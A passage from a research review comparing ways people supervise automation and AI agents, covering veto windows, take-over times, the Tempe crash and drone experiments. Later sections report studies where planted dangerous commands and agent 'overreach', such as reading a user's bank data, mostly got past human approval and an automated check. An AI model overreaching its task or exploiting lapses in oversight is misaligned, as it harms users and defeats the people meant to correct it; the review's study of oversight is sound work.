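Finally, an operator may have all the information but lack the knowledge to judge it. A programmer can often judge a raw command that would be meaningless to anyone else. Even experts have limits: in an experiment Olson describes, pilots often accepted risky routes from a flight-planning aid that had not accounted for where a storm was heading. Olson's explanation is that an aid's reasoning can be too complex for its users to assess, so they have the authority to refuse its suggestions but no basis for doing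 so. People may not notice that they lack this understanding. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73 per cent believed that they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the 18 people interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent.

A low catch rate does not show which of these causes produced it. Anthropic called its planted commands "clearly dangerous", which suggests that most testers could have recognised them, but it did not report a comparison group that judged the same commands one at a time with no other work to do. Habit or haste would explain most of the 86 per cent that testers approved if such a group recognised nearly all the commands, but if it recognised only half, even a tester who read every prompt carefully would have approved many of them.

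## When automation acts without asking, do operators step in?

When automation acts without asking, operators often step in late and sometimes not at all. Under management by exception, they have to notice an action, judge that it is wrong and stop it before it does harm. Under full autonomy, they may also have lost track of what the machine was doing and need to work that out before they can take over.

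### A silent aircraft in crossing traffic

Before anyone had built such a system, Dekker and Woods studied what management by exception would demand of air traffic controllers. They invented incidents that could happen if aircraft chose their own routes and controllers handled only the exceptions, then asked four working controllers, a pilot and an airline flight dispatcher to solve them. Working without a time limit, the participants read mock pages from future handbooks and marked proposed movements on a static picture of a radar screen while they argued.

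In the incident the article describes most fully, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft signals that its radio has failed. Its altitude reporting also fails, just after it reports starting a climb. Nobody knows how high it is, and the participants could not agree whether it would continue to its home base or land at the nearest suitable airport.

One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft at once and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and that the spacing might be twice what they needed. If every crew announced each manoeuvre in advance, the messages would overwhelm a busy controller. Taking control of only the leading aircraft would mix controlled and uncontrolled traffic, and might even push aircraft together. A general warning would give little information, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would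 do. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything, since they didn't "have all the parameters".

Dekker and Woods call the choice of when to step in a double bind. A controller who steps in early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so must restrict many of them. That slows traffic, adds to the controller's work and is hard to justify to pilots who see nothing wrong. A controller who waits learns which aircraft are in danger, but by then the situation is already getting worse and there is time to instruct only a few of them.

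Six people discussing a picture can't show how often real controllers would step in too late, and a group may find it harder to decide than a single controller in charge. But the participants had as much time as they wanted and still didn't agree on when to intervene, how many aircraft to control or how tightly to control them. Dekker and Woods accept that practice might help a little, but argue that no training can remove the dilemma.

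Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene. Practitioners told Dekker and Woods that a late intervention often ends in a close call, after which controllers step in earlier. But when they step in early, they can't tell whether they needed to. They may then drift back to intervening late, until they have another close call.

### Why a flag doesn't settle it

An obvious remedy is to have a computer tell the operator when to step in, but it is hard to decide what the computer should report. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is a departure from normal in the process, from an exception, which is a judgement that others are not handling the situation well or soon won't be.

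Suppose wind pushes a drone off its route. That is an anomaly, but the operator doesn't need to act if the autopilot is already bringing the drone back. It becomes an exception if the autopilot can't correct the drift. A computer can easily measure the drone's distance from the route, but predicting whether the autopilot will succeed is much harder.

Most flags indicate that some measurement has crossed a threshold, and Dekker and Woods argue that designers typically set the threshold too early or too late. If an alarm sounded ten minutes before two aircraft would pass too close, the controller would get many needless warnings, because the crews would resolve many of these conflicts themselves. If it sounded one minute before, more of the warnings would be justified, but the controller would have almost no time to resolve the conflict.

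A related problem arose in steel mills in the 1970s. Supervisors of newly automated equipment could see little of what the process was doing and did not know how their own actions would interfere with the corrections the machine was already making. The supervisors frequently let problems escalate, according to a 1976 report that Dekker and Woods cite.

### Controllers who watch and controllers who control

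In 2001 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman measured what air traffic controllers lose when they monitor traffic instead of controlling it. Certified controllers worked with simulated traffic in two roles. In the active role, they looked for developing conflicts between aircraft and resolved them by issuing instructions. In the passive role, they only watched and clicked a button when they saw a conflict coming. The experimenters used the same traffic for both roles, with changed call signs and routes, so that neither role had easier conflicts.

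*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that controllers who were in control spotted conflicts about 251 seconds ahead on average, against 197 seconds when they only watched. Watching delayed detection by almost two minutes in heavy traffic, with about 17 aircraft on the screen, but caused no delay with about 11.

The two roles did not differ significantly in how many conflicts the controllers missed. Traffic mattered far more, as controllers missed 15 per cent of conflicts in moderate traffic and 65 per cent in heavy traffic. However, controllers who only watched found conflicts later, which may leave too little time to resolve them in heavy traffic.

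Controllers also tended to remember aircraft altitudes better when they were in control (17 per cent) than when they were not (6 per cent), though they remembered few in either role. Giving instructions may keep the traffic fresh in the controller's mind. Controllers may also have searched earlier when they knew they would have to solve any problem they found. They were new to unstructured traffic, and practice might shrink the gap.

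Free flight was supposed to make room for more aircraft, but monitoring worked worst in heavy traffic. *Monitoring* (2022), from CANSO, the industry body for air navigation services, still described air traffic control as relying heavily on controllers' own interventions and questioned whether a monitoring role was the right approach.

### Twenty seconds to object

A veto window gives the operator a known time in which to step in, and simple arithmetic shows how much depends on its length. Suppose an operator supervises four drones, and each drone announces a new route 20 seconds before following it. The operator looks at each drone in turn for ten seconds, and so comes back to the same drone every 40 seconds. If announcements come at random moments and make no sound, a visit to the right drone begins inside the window half the time. An operator who recognises 60 per cent of the wrong routes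 they examine then stops 30 per cent of all wrong routes:

catch rate = window / cycle × share recognised = 20 / 40 × 0.60 = 30%

The formula holds as long as the window is no longer than the cycle, which is the time the operator takes to go round all the drones. If the window is longer, the operator reaches every route in time and catches the full 60 per cent.

| Veto window | Catch rate with four drones (40-second cycle) | Catch rate with eight drones (80-second cycle) |
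|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 15% | 7.5% |
| 20 s | 30% | 15% |
| 40 s | 60% | 30% |
| 80 s | 60% | 60% |

Under consent, the same operator would catch 60 per cent with any number of drones, because each route is held until the operator reviews it. But with four drones, a route would wait 20 seconds on average before the operator looks at it, and longer if the operator falls behind. When the automation acts without asking, the short window for stopping a route also halves needless overrides, because the operator examines only half of the sound routes in time.

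The calculation counts a visit that begins in the last second of the window, when the operator would hardly have time to judge the route, and ignores a visit already under way when the announcement appears. The catch rate would be 45 per cent if any overlap between visit and window were enough, and 15 per cent if the operator needed a full ten-second visit before the deadline. The calculation also assumes that visits are evenly spaced. If they began at random moments but still averaged 40 seconds apart, only about 39 per cent of windows would contain the start of one, and the catch rate would fall to 24 per cent.

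The operator's skill also stays at 60 per cent throughout, although a countdown might make people hurry. A tone with each announcement could direct operators to the right drone at once, but it would interrupt their check of another drone, usually for a route with nothing wrong.

Heavy workload makes a short window for intervening worse. If each visit takes 20 seconds instead of 10, the cycle doubles and the catch rate with four drones falls to 15 per cent. This is another reason to doubt the airline pilots' leaning towards management by exception when they were busy.

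### Losing track of the machine

An operator who takes over from a fully autonomous machine has to know what it was doing. Researchers call this situation awareness, which includes seeing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations or decisions from stored rules. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

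Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people follow a decision differently when they don't have to make it. This would also explain why pilots whose clearances loaded automatically knew less about their aircraft than pilots who typed them in. If so, telling operators to pay attention will only partly help, since someone can watch closely without doing the thinking that helps them remember the situation.

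Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose engine gradually failed. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not realise how serious the fault was until the autopilot was no longer flying the aircraft. The jet then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

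Automation usually helps while it works. In an experiment by Kaber and Endsley, 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The students let the most boxes through when they worked entirely by hand, and fewer as the computer did more. But they eliminated the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer only helped carry it out, and fewer when it also helped devise strategies.

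### How long does it take to take over?

Driving experiments have measured take-over time, which runs from a request to take over or a dangerous event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 45 miles per hour (72 km/h), a car travels about 55 metres in that time.

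Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing one study with another.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Driver holds a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Driver does a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 s longer |
| Driver takes over for the second time | 1.00 s shorter |
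| Car issues a take-over request | 0.58 s shorter |
| Request includes sound instead of being visual only | 1.41 s shorter (few studies) |

Drivers take over faster after doing it just once before, which suggests that much of the first delay comes from surprise or not knowing what to do. Experiments that repeat the event many times will therefore make drivers look faster than they would be in a rare emergency.

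These times are also a poor guide to how drivers respond to errors that the car doesn't detect, because only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a take-over request. When conditions were compared within the same study, drivers responded faster with a request. Across all the studies, drivers without a request were slightly faster on average (2.40 seconds against 2.75), but requests were much more common in experiments where drivers were free to stop watching the road.

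Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that a group's mean takeover time may hide individuals who took much longer, and that collisions come from such outliers. They add that the analysis measured how fast drivers took over but not how well they drove afterwards.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, a newer analysis of 51 studies, also covered driving and found that faster take-overs went with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Reacting quickly may not cause the crashes, since a dangerous situation can produce both. Still, the finding means that a short take-over time is not in itself a sign of good supervision.

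Both analyses found that drivers take over faster when alerted, but their estimates of the effect differ. The newer analysis found a 65 per cent reduction in take-over time, while Zhang and colleagues found a reduction of 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of their overall mean. The results for traffic and urgency also conflict. Zhang and colleagues found slower take-overs in traffic and faster ones in urgent situations, while the newer analysis found the opposite for both. Designers can rely on alerts to speed up take-overs, but not on any single figure for how long a driver will need.

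### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The official investigation, published as NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

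| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors detected the pedestrian |
| 3.9 s | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had her in view |
| 1.2 s | The system determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 s | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 s | The operator began to steer |

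The software had tracked the woman for more than four seconds without recognising her as a person. It kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Once the system recognised the emergency, it held back hard braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second it still did not brake hard, because the designers had ruled out emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking to prevent possible radar interference.

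The design thus left the operator 1.2 seconds, less than half the average take-over time in the driving experiments, and the car would have needed about two more seconds to stop. An operator could have prevented the crash only by seeing the danger before the system recognised it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. (The lower figure may be too strict. By the agency's own speed and braking figures, the car could have stopped in about 21 metres, which would have left nearly a second more.)

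The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Her job required her to look away occasionally to record events on a tablet, but these long looks were towards her phone. The tablet's data also indicate that she was not using the tablet just before the crash.

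But the NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a failure to guard against complacency. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have noticed the danger or the phone. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the video.

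Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. We can't infer from the crash how often operators on those trips looked away or how often they stepped in successfully. But the crash shows that a nominal power to take over offers little protection when the system doesn't detect its own error and the operator has stopped looking.

### Interrupting a coding agent

Programmers increasingly let AI agents act without approving each action, and step in only when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could approve everything in advance. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

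Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

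The change of strategy is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. A new user can refuse a command at the prompt, while someone who has approved everything in advance must interrupt to stop one. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users objected to the same actions as before. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed at the outset from those who gave up after ten.

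Many interruptions were unrelated to errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. If those shares hold for experienced users, these users supply context or corrections in about 3 per cent of turns, and some of that is information they forgot to give at the start.

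Anthropic reports that among its own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people needed to step in less often. That may well be right, but if interventions can fall because the agent has improved, and interruptions can rise because people are monitoring it better, we can't judge how well people supervise from either count.

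Anthropic planted no errors in this study, so it can't provide a catch rate, the share of errors that users stop. Experienced users might stop most of the serious mistakes, or they might interrupt over small annoyances and let the serious ones through. An experiment could test this by planting the same harmful step in the work of new and experienced users, some with approval prompts and some without.

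Long turns are also harder to supervise. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which a user can easily follow, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who leaves the desk during such a turn can no longer usefully manage by exception, even though the stop button still works.

The agent can shorten these unsupervised stretches by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are rather like the flags that Dekker and Woods discussed, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask them at the wrong moments. They also depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, so an agent that is confidently wrong will carry on, much as the car in Tempe did.

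Since the February study, Anthropic has by default replaced most prompts with an automated check, so users now have to notice for themselves any dangerous command the check misses.

Late intervention does less harm in programming than in traffic because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An operator who fails to stop one of the other actions in time may still be able to repair the damage if they later find the error.

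## Which style of interaction works best when the automation makes mistakes?

No interaction style has consistently worked best. Consent did better than exception in one small drone experiment, but later comparisons mostly found no clear difference. Exception can save time when operators are busy, while consent can prevent more wrong actions. The better choice depends on how often the automation is wrong and whether a wrong action does more harm than a late one.

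A clean test would give operators the same automation with the same errors and change only what happens when they do nothing. Few experiments come close to this. Most also change the display or the operators' workload, so it is hard to tell which change affected the results.

### Drones that wait and drones that go ahead

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Twelve people used each style to supervise one, two or four simulated drones, with advice from software that was right either every time or 95 per cent of the time. Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two styles.

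Consent also gave operators the best situational awareness and the most trust in the system, according to a review of research on people who control several drones (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*). Trust in less reliable software fell as the number of drones rose, but it was higher when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

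At 95 per cent reliability, each participant probably encountered only a few errors. Consent's advantage may therefore have come mainly from cases where the automation was correct, so the result is weak evidence about how well people catch errors.

Accounts of a follow-up experiment from 2004 conflict. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports that the experiment found no difference between the styles. But the 2007 review, which Cummings and Mitchell also helped write, cites both experiments as showing that consent was better. The follow-up is therefore doubtful support for consent.

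Cummings and Mitchell also object that both experiments applied one level of automation to the whole system. Controlling a drone involves keeping it stable in the air, navigating it and managing its mission, which includes operating its cameras or weapons. An experiment that changes the level of automation for all three tasks together can't show which of them consent helped with.

*The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences* (Reynolds, 2009) compared management by consent with management by exception in a drone simulator, using pilots, air traffic controllers and people trained in human factors. Performance, workload and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the two styles. This gives no reason to expect a large difference, though a small experiment can miss a real one.

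Management by consent can also fail in the way people usually expect management by exception to fail. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 project by Dunlap and colleagues in which combat drones proposed plans and the operator could accept, reject or replace each one. Operators got into the habit of "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". With more automation, they attacked more targets they should have left alone.

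The review's example of management by exception going wrong is from the Iraq war, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. According to the review, the operators had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice, lacked training on a very complex system, and had confusing displays that were often wrong.

If the system had needed the crew's consent to launch, an unsure crew could have prevented the launch by doing nothing. But a crew that believed the display might have approved the launch anyway, so we can't tell whether requiring consent would have saved the aircraft. It would also have left a hesitant crew unprotected against a real missile.

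### Eight wrong targets

The drone experiment by Mitchell and colleagues is often cited in this debate, although none of its participants worked by consent. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four drones on simulated strike missions. Each person used one of four versions of the software, so only three people used each version.

| Version | What the computer did | Who armed and fired the weapons |
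|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table | Operator |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | Operator |
| Active | Also marked busy periods and suggested deadlines to delay | Operator |
| Exception | Drew the timeline, and gave up to 30 seconds to veto each action | Computer |

Everyone flew two half-hour missions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13. In the busier mission, people working by exception scored significantly higher than those using the active version, but not significantly higher than the other two groups. Scores did not differ significantly in the quieter mission. Drones spent the least time waiting for attention when people worked by exception. This difference was significant compared with the manual version and just missed the usual threshold for significance compared with the other two.

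The counts give little support to the warning in Mitchell and colleagues' summary that the exception version led to more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. Across all 24 missions, drones fired on wrong targets eight times, once in a quieter mission and seven times in busier ones. The exception version did worse than the passive and active versions, but manual control did worst.

The differences between the four versions were far from significant (p = 0.88). Differences this large would usually appear by chance even if all four were equally safe. With three people per version, one person performing badly for half an hour could change the order. The difference between busy and quiet missions is better supported and suggests that workload mattered more than style.

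The computer's errors in this experiment came from following an outdated plan and were not random. Each wrong firing hit a target that commanders had already removed from the orders, and the operator had received a message, with a sound, about the change. Each person nominally had two chances to make this mistake in the quieter mission and three in the busier one, or 60 chances for the whole group. By that count, they made it about 13 per cent of the time.

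Operators under exception correctly cancelled arming or firing 13 times. They used the veto box for five of these and removed the target from the drone's plan for the other eight, although this took more steps. An operator who hears of a problem early can therefore correct it before the veto window opens. The simple calculation in the last section assumed that the operator could act only within the window, so it is too pessimistic for errors of this kind.

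The active version did badly for a reason that has little to do with style. Its operators could ask commanders to delay a deadline, and the chance of approval was

P = 1 − e^(−t/450)

where t is the number of seconds between the request and the deadline. A request made one minute ahead had a 12 per cent chance, one made five minutes ahead had 49 per cent, and one made 15 minutes ahead had 86 per cent. Participants knew only that early requests did better. The software kept pointing out busy periods later in the mission, so they tried to rearrange the whole schedule. They often went on asking for a delay until the last moment, while other drones needed their attention.

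Mitchell and colleagues accept that this result may be specific to their design. Even so, the 2007 review cites the experiment as evidence that performance can drop sharply as workload rises when automation needs the operator's consent to act. The active version prompted operators to consider changes to the timetable, and they fired every weapon by hand. The experiment shows that advice can create extra work, but it doesn't test whether people approve wrong actions.

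The finding that exception improved situation awareness is also uncertain. The experimenters had planned to measure awareness by asking questions during the mission, but the answers did not match their own ratings of each participant, and they used the ratings instead. They gave lower ratings when a drone waited too long at a target or missed it because the operator had lost track. Under exception, the computer fired on time by itself, so operators could get a better rating without being more aware.

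### When checking takes longer

An operator who carefully checks automation may lose the time it was meant to save. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a US Air Force experiment in which people planned routes for one or three simulated drones with three levels of automation. They took longer when the level of automation was high, because they spent time verifying an aid they could not fully rely on.

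The highly automated version took longer because supervisors were doing the checking they are supposed to do, so the extra time alone does not make it the worse design. The delay would be worthwhile if the checking caught enough bad routes, but Ruff and Calhoun do not report whether it did.

The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues had the opposite result. Students whose aid would carry out the repair once they approved its diagnosis took 20.9 seconds to order a repair. Students whose aids left the repair to them took about 28 seconds, although all the aids gave the same diagnosis. Students with the most automated aid checked less on the hardest faults, where confirming the diagnosis meant testing the system and waiting for the effect. More automation can therefore make a task slower or faster, depending on whether people check more or less in response.

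Later Air Force experiments tested how one operator handles two tasks with different levels of automation. Participants first assigned new photography jobs to drones and then replanned the routes to fit. Each task had either low automation, which required many manual selections, or high automation, which required few. Participants finished both tasks faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low.

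A follow-up with a heavier workload found the same advantage on several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this advantage to mode errors, in which an operator acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do.

Choosing the best style for each task separately therefore carries a risk. Consent might suit weapons and exception might suit camera angles, but an operator who moves between them may forget which one applies. An operator who thinks the drone will wait for approval, when it is about to act, could stay silent to block an action and allow it instead. The size of this risk is unknown because these experiments varied the amount of automation rather than comparing consent with exception.

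### Aids that inform and aids that decide

A machine can simply describe the situation and leave the choice of action to the operator, rather than propose an action for the operator to approve or veto. Two older experiments, both described by Manzey and colleagues, suggest that operators are then less likely to follow the machine when it is wrong.

In a 2001 study, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots simulated flights in which ice formed on the wing or the tail. Some pilots had no aid, some had an aid that showed where the ice was, and others had one that also recommended what to do. Both aids considerably increased the number of correct decisions when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action.

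Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a simulated command-and-control task to compare an aid that only organised information with three that gave increasing levels of help with the decision. All four improved performance when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, people made worse decisions than they did unaided, and the loss was greatest when the aid named a single best decision.

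This is probably because people who have to work out the action themselves reconsider the evidence. A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" must still consider what the aircraft is doing before choosing a response, and may notice that something doesn't fit, whereas a pilot given an instruction can carry it out without that step.

The students in the life-support experiment did not fit this pattern.

| What the aid did | Time to order a repair | Time with oxygen outside its range | Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis |
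|---|---|---|---|
| Named the cause | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the steps to take | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried out the steps after approval | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

The most automated aid brought the largest benefits, and no more students accepted its wrong diagnosis than accepted the other aids'. One explanation is that the error came at the start, so once a student had accepted the wrong cause, it made little difference who carried out the repair. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sarter and Schroeder's two aids also gave the same description of the ice and still had different effects. With only 14 students in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference.

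The most automated aid had a different drawback, which appeared at the end of the session, when the experimenters took the aids away and the students worked by hand again. Students who had carried out repairs themselves kept the oxygen level steadier than they had at the start, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs got slightly worse. The second group could still diagnose faults, but they had missed out on practice in controlling the system.

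An earlier study of nearly the same task by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the reverse. People whose aid acted unless they vetoed it coped better after it broke down completely than people whose aid only recommended actions. The fixed veto window may have given them more time to check (see the section on experiments). The study is therefore poor evidence that the veto style is better in general, but it suggests that a forced pause can help when people have nothing more useful to do during it.

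### Does more automation always cost more when it fails?

Many researchers believe these results follow a general rule that the more of a task the machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested the rule in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it harmed performance after failures and reduced situation awareness.

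In the meta-analysis, the harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The experiments on icing and on command and control fit this finding. Under both management by consent and management by exception, the machine has already chosen an action. If the meta-analysis is right, whether the machine should propose an action at all may therefore matter more than what happens when the operator stays silent.

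Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the rule in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They studied professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant's control room and did not find the expected trade-off. They think results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to trained crews who run complicated equipment. This worry is reasonable because a professional crew knows the plant well and shares the work of noticing trouble.

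Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year with *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected that the nuclear experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether more automation helped while it was working. They also argued that the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect, and that the operators' own ratings gave the rule some support.

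The reply only partly answers the challenge. An experiment that doesn't measure routine performance can't test both sides of a trade-off. But designers want to use the rule in control rooms, so it needs supporting evidence from control rooms, not just a failure to disprove it there.

The life-support experiment tested both halves of the rule and supported only part of it. More automation clearly improved routine work and seems to have reduced the students' manual skill, but it did not make them more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. When automation fails, people may overlook a wrong suggestion, take too long to regain control or have forgotten how to do the job by hand, and more automation need not worsen all of these problems equally.

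### Approving actions, reviewing them or writing rules

In Yan's August 2026 experiment, the largest and newest of these comparisons, 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent. The section on approval described the participants who approved every action and those who wrote rules in advance. In another group, an AI model reviewed each of the 18 actions, let some run and passed the rest to the participant.

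Seven of the actions were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

| Design | Overreach stopped | Average number of prompts | Overreach approved when the agent asked | Time spent supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40% | 142 s |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46% | 120 s |
| Rules written by the user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 67% | 129 s, including writing the rules |

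Automated review stopped almost as much overreach as having people approve every action, with just over half as many prompts. The model let eight actions run, all of which the task required, and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. People in both groups therefore decided on the same seven cases, and those that went ahead did so because a person approved them.

The difference of six percentage points between these two groups could easily be due to chance. Yan's confidence intervals for comparisons between groups of this size extend about 12 points in each direction.

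However, the reviewing model had an easy test. It judged each action once, before the experiment, and happened to catch every overreach. A model that faces thousands of varied actions will miss some. For example, Anthropic's automated check let through about one in ten of the planted dangerous commands.

People who wrote their own rules did worst. Most of their rules were "ask", so they still had to make those decisions themselves (see the section on approval). They approved 67 per cent of the overreach they saw, compared with 40 per cent among people who reviewed every action.

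Selection explains part of that gap, because people who objected strongly to an action could ban it with a "never" rule, which left the prompts to people more willing to say yes. But even when we also count the overreach that rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60 per cent of all overreach in this group went ahead, 20 points more than among people who had to approve every action.

Some participants approved actions that they had earlier opposed. Before the simulated day began, participants said how the agent should handle several examples. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to an action but later wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. When the agent asked, participants approved 24 of the 56 actions. The requests may have seemed harmless in context, or having rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

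Firmer rules would have stopped more overreach but also some useful work. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two bad actions and no required ones, but 23 of the 35 people in this group, who couldn't know what the agent would try to do, chose "ask" instead. For spending, sending and deleting, the same kind of action could be required or unwanted, and participants' "never" rules blocked 11 required actions.

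Rules would probably work less well in a real product than in the experiment, because software would have to decide which rule applies to each action. When Yan built such software and tested it separately, it failed to block 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and blocked 4 per cent of those it should have let through. These errors did not affect the experiment's results, because the researcher had checked every category beforehand.

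Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the rule-writing group because it was smaller than the others. These late recruits made up 19 of its 35 members. They do not seem to have caused the result, because among the 94 people assigned at random, the rule-writers did even worse, stopping 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. It is less certain that rule-writing did worse than automated review, because that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

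The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or messages at risk. Over months of use, rules would save more time, and people who had to approve everything might tire of it. None of the designs let the agent act after a countdown, so the experiment did not test management by exception.

### What is waiting worth?

Choosing between consent and exception means weighing delays against errors. Suppose consent delays each drone route by 20 seconds more than exception, and the operator stops 60 per cent of bad routes under consent and 30 per cent under exception, as in the last section's example. Over 1,000 routes, the extra delay totals about 333 minutes.

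If the planner is 90 per cent reliable, 100 of those routes are bad and consent stops 30 more of them. The delay is then worthwhile if each bad route would waste more than 333 / 30, or about 11 minutes. If the planner is 99 per cent reliable, consent stops only three more bad routes, and each would have to waste more than 111 minutes. In general, consent is better when

M > D / [(1 − r) × (H₁ − H₂)]

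where M is the cost of a bad route that gets through, D the extra delay for each route, r the reliability, H₁ the catch rate under consent and H₂ the catch rate under exception. M and D have to be in the same unit, such as seconds. The formula leaves out needless overrides, which also cost something.

Consent is easiest to justify when errors are common or serious, and exception when errors are rare and easy to repair. But the result depends just as much on how well people use the chance to refuse. If a careless operator catches only 35 per cent of bad routes under consent, consent would save time overall only if a bad route from the 90 per cent reliable planner wasted more than an hour. No experiment described here measured all of these quantities for the same task, so designers have to estimate them.

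The table lists which style or aid did best in each comparison. A dash means that no single figure for reliability applies.

| Comparison | Reliability | Measure | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, up to four drones | 95% or 100% | Overall performance | Consent, over manual control and exception |
| Reynolds, drone simulator | – | Performance, workload and awareness | No significant difference between consent and exception |
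| Mitchell and colleagues, four drones | – (plans went out of date) | Time drones spent waiting | Exception |
| Mitchell and colleagues, four drones | – (plans went out of date) | Wrong targets destroyed | No significant difference; eight cases in all |
| Ruff and Calhoun, route planning | Imperfect | Time to plan a route | Less automation |
| Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, command and control | Cases with wrong advice | Accuracy of decisions | No aid; among the aids, those that did not name a single best decision |
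| Manzey and colleagues, life support | About 95% | Speed of repair | Aid that acted after approval |
| Manzey and colleagues, life support | About 95% | Wrong diagnoses accepted | No aid; no significant difference between the aids |
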